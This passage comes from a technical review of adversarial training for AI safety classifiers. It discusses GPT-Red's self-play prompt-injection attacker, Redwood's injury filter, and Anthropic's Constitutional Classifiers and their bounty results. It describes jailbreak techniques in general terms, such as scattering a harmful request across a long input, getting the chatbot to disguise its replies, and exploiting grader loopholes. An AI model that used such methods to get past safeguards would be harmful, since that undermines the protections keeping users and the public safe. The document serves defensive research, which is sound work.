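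They prove that every reply is safe at their equilibrium. The proof assumes that the defender can always refuse safely and always gives the best possible reply, so it never does worse than refusing. The guarantee is therefore almost a restatement of the assumptions. In practice, an automated judge also assigns the rewards, so "safe" can only mean what that judge accepts.

Their experiments are more informative. They compared the full method with versions that had a weaker attacker or none, all starting from the same chatbot.

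| Version | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered | Harmless requests that sound harmful, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Learning attacker, without the 20 rewriting methods | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

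The full method let through more attacks than any of the other trained versions, but it answered more harmless requests than the frozen-attacker version on both tests. The defender trains on both harmful and harmless requests in disguise, so an attacker that learns may force it to judge the request itself rather than the disguise. The versions refuse at different rates, so it is hard to tell which one best separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

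MAGIC also tested saved attackers against saved defenders on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on, the defender caught up, and the results then levelled off, which the paper describes as reaching an equilibrium. But the results would also level off if the attacker had collapsed. DARWIN's attacker later beat MAGIC's released chatbots easily, so the defender still had weaknesses, even if MAGIC's own attacker could no longer find them.

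### GPT-Red

The largest published loop of this kind comes from OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent main models. The defenders are language models, not safety classifiers. Most of the attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. Others are disguised requests for harmful information.

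Each round of self-play has seven steps:

1. Choose a task, such as answering a question from search results, and one defender to carry it out.
2. Choose a place where the attacker may write, such as one search result, and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data.
3. Let the attacker draft attacks and try them on the defender, then submit one. Only the submitted attack counts.
4. Check that the attack is valid, and give the attacker a reward of zero if it isn't.
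5. Insert the attack into the task and let the defender continue.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieves the harmful goal. Reward the defender for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
7. Update both sides by reinforcement learning.

Rewarding the defender for finishing its task discourages it from refusing everything. Trying out attacks in step 3 makes the attacker more efficient. In a test, an attacker with no special training succeeded more often when it tried attacks one after another and revised them than when it made the same number of independent tries.

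The validity checks in step 4 define the admissible inputs. An attacker may change one tool's output or a few unimportant files, because a real outsider could do that, but it can't edit the user's own instructions. Programs and language models check these limits, and sometimes also the attack's length or format. For harmful requests, the checks reject attacks that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for a translation, because the reply would tell the attacker nothing new. Some loopholes remained. In one task, the defender was told not to use special symbols, so the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation.

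### Why many defenders help

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow group of tricks. Wallace and colleagues found that training the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, made its attacks more varied.

Suppose there are nine defenders and each trick works on only three of them. An attacker that always uses the same trick succeeds a third of the time, but one that first tests which tricks work on the defender it faces can succeed nearly every time. The attacker therefore has an incentive to test first. With a single defender, it would lose nothing by repeating the one trick that works.

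In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, the attacks found against one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each. Developers of a safety classifier could use a similar setup by attacking several saved versions of it and other companies' guard models.

### Trained and frozen attackers

Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three attackers: a frozen language model, the same kind of model that could also test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest on held-out tests and had the best final result. MAGIC's comparison was less conclusive, but it used much smaller models and different measures.

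Training only the attacker didn't work as well either. The attacker became good at beating the defender it trained against, but it was worse against others and more likely to end up using only a few tricks. In self-play, later attackers were better than earlier ones against nearly all saved defenders. FORK's attackers did not improve steadily like this, since different versions were strongest against different guardrails.

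### How GPT-5.6 did on unfamiliar attacks

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, one of its main language models. It had already used weaker versions of the attacker on each model since GPT-5.2, so the loop also ran across model generations. Wallace and colleagues tested the result in several ways.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, new sets of tasks and a new field (coding), all kept out of training | Resisted more than 50% in every group, and 89% in the best |
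| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 public contest | Less than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks written by people in that contest | None succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

In the first test, they trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. This split is a harder test than holding out attacks at random. In the worst group, many attacks still got through.

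The perfect score against human attacks is limited evidence of robustness, because the contestants wrote those attacks for earlier models and could not revise them against GPT-5.6. In the second test, GPT-Red could revise its attacks, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red and may have learned their patterns. A different attacker might do better. Some of the failures in the second test may be grading errors, and that test left out the extra protections that surround a real product.

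OpenAI calls robustness "far from solved". GPT-Red also had less training on long conversations, images and disguised requests for harmful information than on text injections. Disguised requests are the closest of these to what most safety classifiers face, so the results are weaker evidence about the attacks that matter most for those classifiers.

### When to update, what to keep and when to stop

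Published loops alternate between training the attacker and training the classifier at very different rates, from every 15 training steps in MAGIC to after a complete training run in CHASE. Following a fixed schedule is less important than keeping the attacker and classifier closely enough matched for both to learn. A reasonable rule of thumb is to keep the attacker's success rate between 10% and 90%. At either limit, about a third of groups of four tries still contain both successes and failures. Above 90%, more attacks will mostly repeat what the developers already know, so they should retrain the classifier. Below 10%, the attacker needs more training or new ideas before they do so. Developers should also retrain early if most new failures are copies of old ones, whatever the success rate.

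The newest classifier may have forgotten how to catch earlier attacks, so developers should save every version of the classifier and the attacker. They can then choose a classifier from the cross-play matrix, which lists each attacker's success rate against each classifier. First they should set each classifier's threshold so that all of them wrongly block the same share of harmless inputs. Then they can pick the classifier whose most dangerous attacker has the lowest success rate, using the average across attackers to break ties.

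Small test sets make this choice unreliable. With 65 scenarios and a success rate near a third, a single entry in the matrix has a standard error of about six percentage points. FORK's first update reduced average attack success by 14.5 points, which is probably a real improvement, but the second update's further 3.8-point reduction could easily be noise. Detecting a difference that small would take about 1,100 scenarios per version if the samples were independent, though testing both versions on the same scenarios usually reduces that number. The chosen version also needs a final test on scenarios not used for training or selection, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to underestimate the true attack success rate.

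It makes sense to stop when two updates in a row bring no measurable improvement on held-out attacks, or when further gains would push over-blocking past its limit. By the first rule, FORK's loop could have ended after four guardrail updates, and the version from the second update would be the one to keep. CHASE was still improving, though its reductions in the harm score had shrunk from 0.207 to 0.110 to 0.047.

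Before ending the loop, developers should train a new attacker from scratch against the chosen classifier, preferably starting from a different language model, even if the loop's own attacker rarely succeeds. If the new attacker soon finds new kinds of failure, the old one had been limiting the search, and the next round should use the new attacker.

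## Two human red-teaming programmes and their results

Most of the loops described so far used language models as attackers, which made it cheap to run many rounds. Two other programmes relied mainly on paid people to attack a safety classifier, a practice called human red-teaming. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, trained a classifier to keep injuries out of stories and measured the effect of retraining it on its failures. Anthropic built classifiers to protect a commercial chatbot and offered rewards to people who could break them.

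### Redwood's injury filter

Paul Christiano proposed the Redwood project, which tested his 2018 argument for adversarial training in practice. The system received three sentences from a story and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries to stand in for catastrophes because ordinary readers can recognise an injury and a fairly small model can learn to, but no simple program can check for one. A completion (the added sentence) counted as injurious if it described or implied a new physical injury to a person or animal, or made an existing injury worse.

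The stories came from an archive of about 300 gigabytes of fan fiction. A language model trained on them generated the completions, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored each one. If the classifier rejected a completion, the system drew another, up to 100 times. The team hoped to build a filter that never let through a completion containing an injury, as far as anyone could tell.

They trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt with its completion. They chose prompts likely to lead to injuries, and 10% of the snippets were injurious. They then attacked the classifier in three ways and added the results to the training data.

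| Attack | How it worked | Training examples | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors wrote snippets while watching the classifier's score | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrase | GPT-3, a language model, reworded the manual examples, and the team kept versions the classifier accepted | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted | Contractors edited injurious snippets with the help of software | 4,904 | 62% |

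The software highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far they would lower it. Other people then labelled the edited text, and they often disagreed with the attackers, as the last column shows. The three attacks produced nearly 19,000 examples, of which only about 6,400 were injurious. The rest still served as harmless training examples close to the boundary.

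During both the manual and the tool-assisted attacks, the team replaced the target classifier with a retrained one only once. They also tried to train a language model to write attacks, without success.

### What the strict threshold achieved

To choose a threshold, Ziegler and colleagues asked readers to compare pairs of completions, then picked the lowest threshold at which filtering hardly affected which completions readers preferred. This threshold was between 0.17% and 0.21%, depending on the classifier. In a final check, readers preferred the filtered completions about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

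For the main test, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries. Labellers marked 2,447 of them, or 2.4%, as injurious. The team compared four classifiers, each trained on data from one more attack than the last. To keep the training sets the same size, they removed an ordinary snippet for every attack example they added.

| Training data | Misses among 2,447 | Harmless completions blocked | Estimated failure rate after filtering | 95% interval |
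|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 2 | 25.5% | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
| Plus manual attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5% | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

The failure rate isn't simply the share of accepted test snippets that are injurious, because the system redraws after every rejection. Suppose the classifier accepts only one in 50 completions of a violent prompt. The system will keep drawing until something gets through, so a miss on that prompt is much more likely to reach the reader than the raw count suggests. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues correct for this by weighting each accepted snippet by $1/a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the share of completions of prompt $x$ that the classifier accepts. With $c_i = 1$ for an injurious snippet and 0 for a harmless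 one, the estimate is

$$\hat{F} = \frac{\sum_i c_i / a(x_i)}{\sum_i 1/a(x_i)},$$

where the sums run over the accepted snippets. The miss on the violent prompt then counts 50 times as much as a miss on a prompt whose completions all pass.

Filtering with the baseline classifier, before any adversarial training, therefore cut injurious completions from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, roughly an 800-fold reduction. The retrained classifiers were not measurably better or worse, although a difference of one miss could hardly have shown a change (a later section explains how many samples it would take to detect one). The team also compared all four classifiers at looser thresholds, where misses are more common, and again saw no meaningful difference. Dinan's detector, by contrast, lost precision on ordinary comments after retraining.

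Most of the misses were debatable. The four classifiers missed four different snippets between them, and Ziegler and colleagues judged only one to be clearly injurious, a passing mention that a character had died. The final classifier caught that one. Its two misses were a remark that someone hadn't looked well and an indirect hint that a person had died in the past.

### What retraining achieved

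Retraining did make failures harder to find. The team timed contractors attacking the baseline classifier and the final one, with and without the software.

| | Minutes per failure, baseline | Minutes per failure, final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (95% interval 12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

The attackers needed about twice as long in both cases. The tool saved them 35% to 40% of their time. An earlier informal trial with one contractor had suggested a tenfold speed-up, but the larger experiment replaced that estimate.

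Contractors also used the tool to attack all four classifiers, and the team tested each set of attacks on the other three. Later classifiers caught more of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that retraining had failed to fix.

The failures also seemed to become milder. One researcher, who didn't know which classifier each snippet had fooled, rated ten snippets per classifier for how severe and clear the injury was. Average ratings were lower for the later classifiers. In the worst snippet that fooled the baseline, a character had lost a hand, while the worst one for the final classifier implied that a character's father had died earlier. However, when team members attacked their own classifiers with the tool, they produced more direct injuries than the contractors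 had. The mild examples may therefore reflect the contractors' habits as much as the classifier's strength.

### Redwood's reassessment

The team later said that its first public summary had been too positive and had given a misleading impression of the project's results. After the paper came out, a team member used the tool to write a completion in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being an injury, below even the strict threshold. The example was a clear case of the failure the project had set out to eliminate, and it took about 40 minutes to find.

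Daniel Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the original hopes. He said that the classifier had gained some protection against the kinds of attack it was trained on, but that other attacks would probably still work.

The team found that the classifier had not fitted its training attacks well. With the threshold at 0.5, it marked more than 99% of a validation set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had called 67% of that set injurious. The team thought the classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 attack examples. Retraining could still help at the strict threshold, because a score can rise from 0.001 to 0.05 and remain far below 0.5, and the timing results suggest that it did.

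One reader tried the exploding-eyes passage on GPT-3, a far larger model. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked directly but caught it when told to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising because they had written the passage to fool their own classifier. A fair comparison would measure how long it takes to find a failure in GPT-3 with the same tools.

The team also blamed how they had collected the attacks. Many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, and the classifier was updated too rarely to force them to find another. More frequent retraining on smaller batches might have made them search more widely. The team suspected much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the attackers' style, a problem discussed in the section on retraining.

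The instructions made this worse by requiring contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, which favoured borderline cases. The training data contained few blatant injuries disguised well enough to get past the classifier, so it is not surprising that it still missed one. The team thought paying for the most blatant failures would have worked better.

The team also had doubts about the task. A classifier can miss an injury simply because it doesn't understand the story, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes. These mistakes would reveal little about the failures Christiano cared about most, in which a capable system causes harm on purpose. The team suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the story writer itself, so that failing would require some skill.

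They did not conclude that adversarial training doesn't work, because better choices might have produced a better result. That seems fair, but it also means the experiment can't show how effective a well-run version would be.

### Failure rate, search cost and worst case

Redwood's results differed across the three meanings of shrinking the failure region. The strict threshold greatly reduced the failure rate. Retraining doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure but did not measurably change the failure rate. The worst case remained bad, since a determined attacker could still get a description of a blatant injury past the filter in less than an hour.

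The baseline system had a failure rate of 0.003%, so someone reading its filtered completions at random would expect to read about 33,000 before finding a failure, which the team estimated would cost around \$10,000. A contractor using the tool found one in 13 minutes, for about \$8.

The comparison overstates the tool's benefit. Contractors without it needed only 20 minutes, so most of the time saved came from deliberately searching for failures. The attackers' task was also easier in some respects, because they could write completions that the story model would almost never have produced. If the timing tests also used the 5% limit for submitting training examples, some of the failures counted in the 13-minute figure would not have passed the finished filter.

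Ziegler told Filan that he wanted both measures because a system that behaves well in training might intend to misbehave later in one of two ways. It might misbehave at random, so rarely that training is unlikely to catch it, in which case the failure rate on ordinary inputs is the relevant measure. Or it might wait for a situation that could only occur after deployment. It would then never fail on ordinary inputs, and only a deliberate search could find a failure.

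### Training data from written rules

Anthropic had a narrower aim, which was to stop people without expert knowledge from using its chatbot, Claude, to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a chatbot that get past its safeguards and reliably draw detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. A novice would need help with many steps and couldn't tell whether an answer was right, so an occasional answer should be much less useful than a method that works reliably.

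The paper supports this argument with a simple model. A weapon takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and an answer with half the detail gives 50%. Based on the best attacker's results, the model assumes that someone using the guarded chatbot gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The average chance per step is then $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$, and the chance of finishing falls by a factor of

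$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50} \approx 36{,}000.$$

The paper's own simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, but this result depends heavily on allowing only one try at each step. If a person had three independent tries at each step, the chance of finishing all 50 would be about 54% with the guarded chatbot and 99% with an unguarded one. Real retries aren't fully independent, because someone with a bad answer may repeat the same mistake. The paper presents the model as an illustration and acknowledges that people may recover from errors by asking again.

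Anthropic did not ask people to label thousands of examples. It generated the training data from its constitution, the written list of restricted and permitted content:

1. A language model trained to help with any request writes requests covering every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies, and another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Automated methods translate, paraphrase and disguise the text, sometimes in several ways at once.
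4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks.
5. The developers train the classifiers on this material together with ordinary harmless text.

Each example gets its label from the category that prompted it, so the developers can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new data. To reduce over-blocking, they added harmless topics that a classifier blocked too often to the permitted list and retrained it. In one experiment, adding the data generated from the permitted list made the classifiers over 40% more robust at a fixed level of over-blocking.

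Automatic labels can still be wrong. Attacks from step 4 improved the first prototype, but the team left them out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the restricted categories, which made the labels noisy.

The first generation used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read only the reply. The reply classifier updated its score with each new token so that it could stop a harmful answer partway through. In a test on about 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, 1.17% revealed harmful information before the system stopped them.

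Anthropic first tried training the chatbot itself on successful attacks. In early experiments, the protection did not carry over well to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code, so the team turned to separate classifiers.

### The first bounty programme

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, choosing them for their available time, experience and ethical judgment. They included academic researchers, professional red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times.

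The attackers knew how the system was built. They had to find one jailbreak that worked on ten questions about weapons, and a report could earn up to \$15,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of details taken from an unguarded model's replies. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, attackers learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

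They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that range. The estimate comes from usage logs adjusted with the attackers' own reports of their hours, so it may be too high. Anthropic paid out about \$95,000.

Of the 113 reports, nine passed on more than six of the ten questions and none passed on all ten. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no attacker succeeded on more than six, even with all their reports combined. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so the choice of questions affects the result.

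One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Harmful text reached the attacker even though the classifier had worked. The classifier's scores alone would not have revealed this failure.

The more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the thousands of hours of testing apply to a system Anthropic could not have sold.

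The later version had an acceptable rate of over-blocking, but it covered only chemical weapons, and the paper reports only automated tests of it. It reduced the success rate of generated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. Over-blocking was much worse close to the restricted subject, where the classifiers blocked 26% of a set of very hard but harmless chemistry questions.

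### Weaknesses of the first design

Cunningham and colleagues then had human red-teamers attack a first-generation design with realistic thresholds. The design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of which worked on all eight questions. They reported that those four took an average of 27 hours to find.

Universal jailbreaks were therefore possible against this type of system, although nobody had found one against the prototype. Looser thresholds are a likely reason for the difference, but the questions, the chatbot and the classifiers had also changed, so comparing the two programmes doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

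The successful attacks exploited two weaknesses. Some scattered a harmful request across a long, otherwise harmless input, so that the input classifier missed it but the chatbot pieced it together. Others got the chatbot to disguise its reply, as with the riddles described earlier. The output classifier didn't receive the request, so retraining it on replies could not have fully solved the second problem.

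These disguises also make the chatbot less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, and 32.3% and 49% with the two disguises. This reassured Anthropic only a little, because one disguise did much less damage than the other, so attackers could probably find others that do even less.

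### The second generation

The main remedy was the exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It also helps against scattered requests, which become easier to spot once the chatbot starts reassembling them. The team used its existing type of input classifier for this job, with no special training.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the first-generation pair, so the team looked for ways to reduce this. It first tried a two-stage system, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small one uses a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. On average, the system therefore uses $1/3 + 0.1 \approx 0.43$ of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because a flagged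 exchange only gets a second check.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe. As a chatbot writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe scores the exchange by taking a weighted sum of them. This adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

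Training the probe posed a problem because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to ask about weapons. Standard training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 0.5, halfway between the two labels. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving the loss at each token a weight of

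$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's raw score at token $t$, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a block. The setting $\tau$, which was 1, controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. Suppose a harmful exchange has only two scored points, −3 at the harmless opening and +2 where the harm appears. The opening gets a weight of only 0.7%, so the probe receives almost no penalty for treating it as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the highest score, so a false alarm receives a heavy penalty.

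When the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two raw scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This worked better than combining two separate classifiers, whose scores were more alike.

The team put all four systems through human red-teaming.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
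|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the first design. This reduction is much clearer than the gain in robustness. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the first design's rate, and that difference could be luck.

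The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to \$35,000, gave attackers sample questions with their marking schemes, paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones, and replaced half of the questions. Better-informed attackers should have found more vulnerabilities, which makes the low rates more impressive. However, the lower rewards for partial attacks may have led them to find fewer.

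The number of attempts is also a poor measure of human effort. The final programme's 198,000 attempts took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, so much of the work was probably automated. The one high-risk vulnerability took its finder 30 hours. The average of 1,736 hours per high-risk vulnerability includes the time of everyone who failed, so a skilled attacker may need far less.

No attacker in the final programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

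### Comparing the two programmes

| | Redwood's final classifier | Anthropic's final system |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | One completion that describes or implies an injury | Detailed answers to more than five of eight questions from one attack |
| Failure rate in ordinary use | About 0.002% | Not reported |
| Search cost | 26 minutes with the tool, 44 without | One success in 1,736 hours, which took its finder 30 |
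| Worst known failure | A blatant death, found in about 40 minutes | One high-risk vulnerability |
| Over-blocking | 24.5% of harmless completions | At most 0.05% of real traffic |

Anthropic's attackers had a harder task than Redwood's, so the difference in search effort in the table doesn't show that Anthropic's system is 60 or 70 times more robust. Redwood's attackers needed one success, which could be borderline, while Anthropic's needed a single method that drew detailed answers to most of a list of hard questions. Anthropic's attackers would have found failures sooner if every harmful answer had counted as one. Anthropic's classifiers were also built on much more capable models.

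Redwood could estimate a failure rate from a random sample because 2.4% of unfiltered completions were injurious, which gave it 2,447 test cases. Serious requests for help with weapons are presumably far rarer in ordinary conversations, so a random sample of the same size might contain none. Anthropic could measure over-blocking on real traffic, but it had to rely on attackers to find harmful content its classifiers missed.

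The programmes also had different limits on over-blocking. Redwood could use a very strict threshold, which reduced the failure rate more than all of the adversarial training did. Anthropic's prototype was similarly strict and resisted attacks well, but it blocked too much to be usable. Later versions had to protect users while refusing less than one exchange in a thousand.

Redwood provides better evidence about the effect of retraining alone. It trained the same model on four datasets of equal size, which differed only in the attacks they contained, and had the same pool of attackers test the resulting classifiers. Anthropic tested whole systems and changed the classifiers, the thresholds and often the chatbot between tests, so its results can't show how much any set of attack examples contributed. Its clearest improvement came from using the attackers' findings to change what the classifier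 received as input.

Redwood's experiment would be worth repeating with Anthropic's classifiers. The developers could train two versions of a classifier, one with the attacks from earlier bounty programmes and one without, and set the thresholds so that both block the same share of harmless traffic. New attackers could then work on both without knowing which was which. The difference in the time they needed to find failures in each would measure how much training on past attacks had helped.

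## Limits on how far the failure region can shrink

Redwood's retraining doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure, but they could still find them. How far adversarial training can shrink the failure region $F$ depends largely on how well the classifier generalizes from one failure to the others.

### Learning a single cut-off

In the most favourable case, the classifier has only one number to learn. Suppose every input has a position between 0 and 1 and is harmful exactly when that position is at or above an unknown cut-off $c$. Training starts with no information about $c$, so the classifier's first cut-off is 0.5, and it blocks every input at or above that.

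If the attacker finds a miss at 0.4, $c$ can't be higher than 0.4, and the remaining range runs from 0 to 0.4. If a user instead reports that the classifier blocked a harmless case at 0.7, $c$ must lie between 0.7 and 1. The learner guesses the middle of whatever range remains. Either kind of error removes at least half of that range, so ten errors leave at most $1/2^{10}$, or 1/1024, of the original range. The misses lie between $c$ and the current guess, so $F$ covers at most half of what is left.

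This works only if the rule is a single cut-off, every label is correct, the search finds an error whenever one exists, and the learner receives examples of over-blocking as well as misses.

Suppose $c$ is 0.8 and nobody reports over-blocking. The first guess of 0.5 causes no misses, so the learner never changes it. $F$ is empty, but the classifier keeps blocking every harmless case between 0.5 and 0.8.

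A single wrong label can do similar damage. If $c$ is 0.6 and the labeller mistakes a harmless case at 0.3 for a miss, the learner wrongly limits its search for $c$ to between 0 and 0.3. A correct report of over-blocking at 0.4 would contradict that label, but the learner wouldn't know which of the two to discard. A labeller who is right 95% of the time gets ten independent labels all right only about 60% of the time.

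The search also gets harder as the range shrinks. An attacker who tries 100 random positions has only about a 10% chance of hitting errors that cover a thousandth of the line. When the attacker finds none, the learner doesn't move its guess, and progress stops while errors remain.

Finally, the rule may be more complicated than the learner assumes. Suppose inputs between 0.2 and 0.3 are harmful as well as those above 0.8. After a miss at 0.25, a learner that can only move one cut-off must lower it to 0.25 or below, which blocks all the harmless cases between 0.3 and 0.8. A more flexible classifier could learn both regions, but it would need to be trained on errors from both.

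### A thousand separate patches

At the other extreme, $F$ might consist of 1,000 unrelated patches, such as harmful requests written in 1,000 different codes. Training on one code doesn't help with the others, so each round repairs only one patch. Training on ten errors, which was enough to locate the cut-off almost exactly, repairs only 1% of the patches here. After 700 rounds, 300 patches remain.

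The later patches also take longer to find. Suppose there are 1,000 patches, and each try has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting any particular one. The first patch then takes 1,000 tries to find on average, and the last takes another million after all the others have been found. The first 700 take about 1.2 million tries in total, and the other 300 take about 6.3 million more.

Real classifiers fall between these extremes. DARWIN's guard, for example, improved against attack families it had never trained on but still missed many of them.

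### What a doubled search cost means

Attackers usually hit some patches of $F$ more often than others, so the number of tries they need is a poor guide to the size of $F$. Suppose an attacker succeeds once in 50 tries, and half of its successes come from ten patches and half from the other 990.

| Patches repaired | Patches left | Tries per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 |
| The ten favourites | 990 | 100 |
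| The other 990 | 10 | 100 |

The expected number of tries, $1/q(F)$, doubles in both cases, although $F$ shrinks by 1% in one and 99% in the other. The doubling shows only that $q(F)$, this attacker's chance of hitting the region, has halved. Redwood's timing results are compatible with either kind of change. An attacker who favours different inputs might find failures just as quickly after the first repair.

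### Version spaces and disagreement regions

Learning theory describes the cut-off and the patches in the same terms. The version space is the set of rules that fit every label so far. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two of those rules disagree. If the correct rule and the learner's rule are both in the version space, all of the learner's errors lie in the disagreement region. For the cut-off, this region is the remaining range.

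When the number of possible rules is finite, the learner can classify each input by a majority vote of the version space, the rules that fit every label seen so far. If the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the learner discards them. A learner that starts with $H$ rules can therefore make at most $\log_2 H$ errors. For a cut-off with 1,024 possible positions, the limit is ten errors. If each of 1,000 patches could be harmful or harmless independently of the others, there are $2^{1000}$ rules and the limit is 1,000 errors. Each error still removes at least half of the remaining rules, but it may reveal only whether one patch is harmful.

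If the cut-off can be any real number, an adversary can force errors forever, in an ever smaller range. However small the remaining range, the adversary can pick a point inside it and choose the answer that makes the learner wrong. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, use this as an example of a class with infinite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many errors an adversary can force. Rules that mark at most $k$ inputs as harmful have dimension $k$, so the errors on 1,000 patches eventually run out.

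Blanchard and Kpotufe then restrict the adversary to picking a probability distribution from an allowed set in each round. The next input is drawn at random from that distribution. The adversary can choose any input if the set contains every distribution, but if the set contains only one, the learner faces ordinary random sampling.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much probability the adversary can put on inputs where the remaining rules disagree. Blanchard and Kpotufe consider a tree of possible rounds. At each branching point, two rules must disagree on a region that some allowed distribution hits with probability at least $\epsilon$. The depth of the deepest such tree limits how long an adversary that plans ahead can keep causing errors at that rate. A class of rules that is learnable under random sampling is also learnable against this adversary exactly when this depth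 is finite for every $\epsilon$.

For the cut-off, suppose the adversary can't give any interval a probability more than ten times its length. After ten errors the range is at most 1/1024 long, so the adversary can hit it with a probability of at most 10/1024, or just under 1%. This limit reasonably describes an attacker who has to write plausible text and can't aim precisely. An attacker who can submit any string is closer to the unrestricted adversary.

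An adversary that adapts to the learner's answers can be harder to learn against than one that fixes its choices in advance. For linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum, Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that the same sets of distributions are learnable against both adversaries, though the speed of learning may differ.

These results assume that the learner sees the correct label after every input, but operators of a safety classifier rarely find out about a miss unless someone looks for it. The guarantee is also relative to the best rule in a fixed class, so a learner can meet it and still miss a lot if that rule is poor.

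### Small error sets in high dimensions

The sphere example in the first section, in which a small error set lies close to most inputs, comes from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions.

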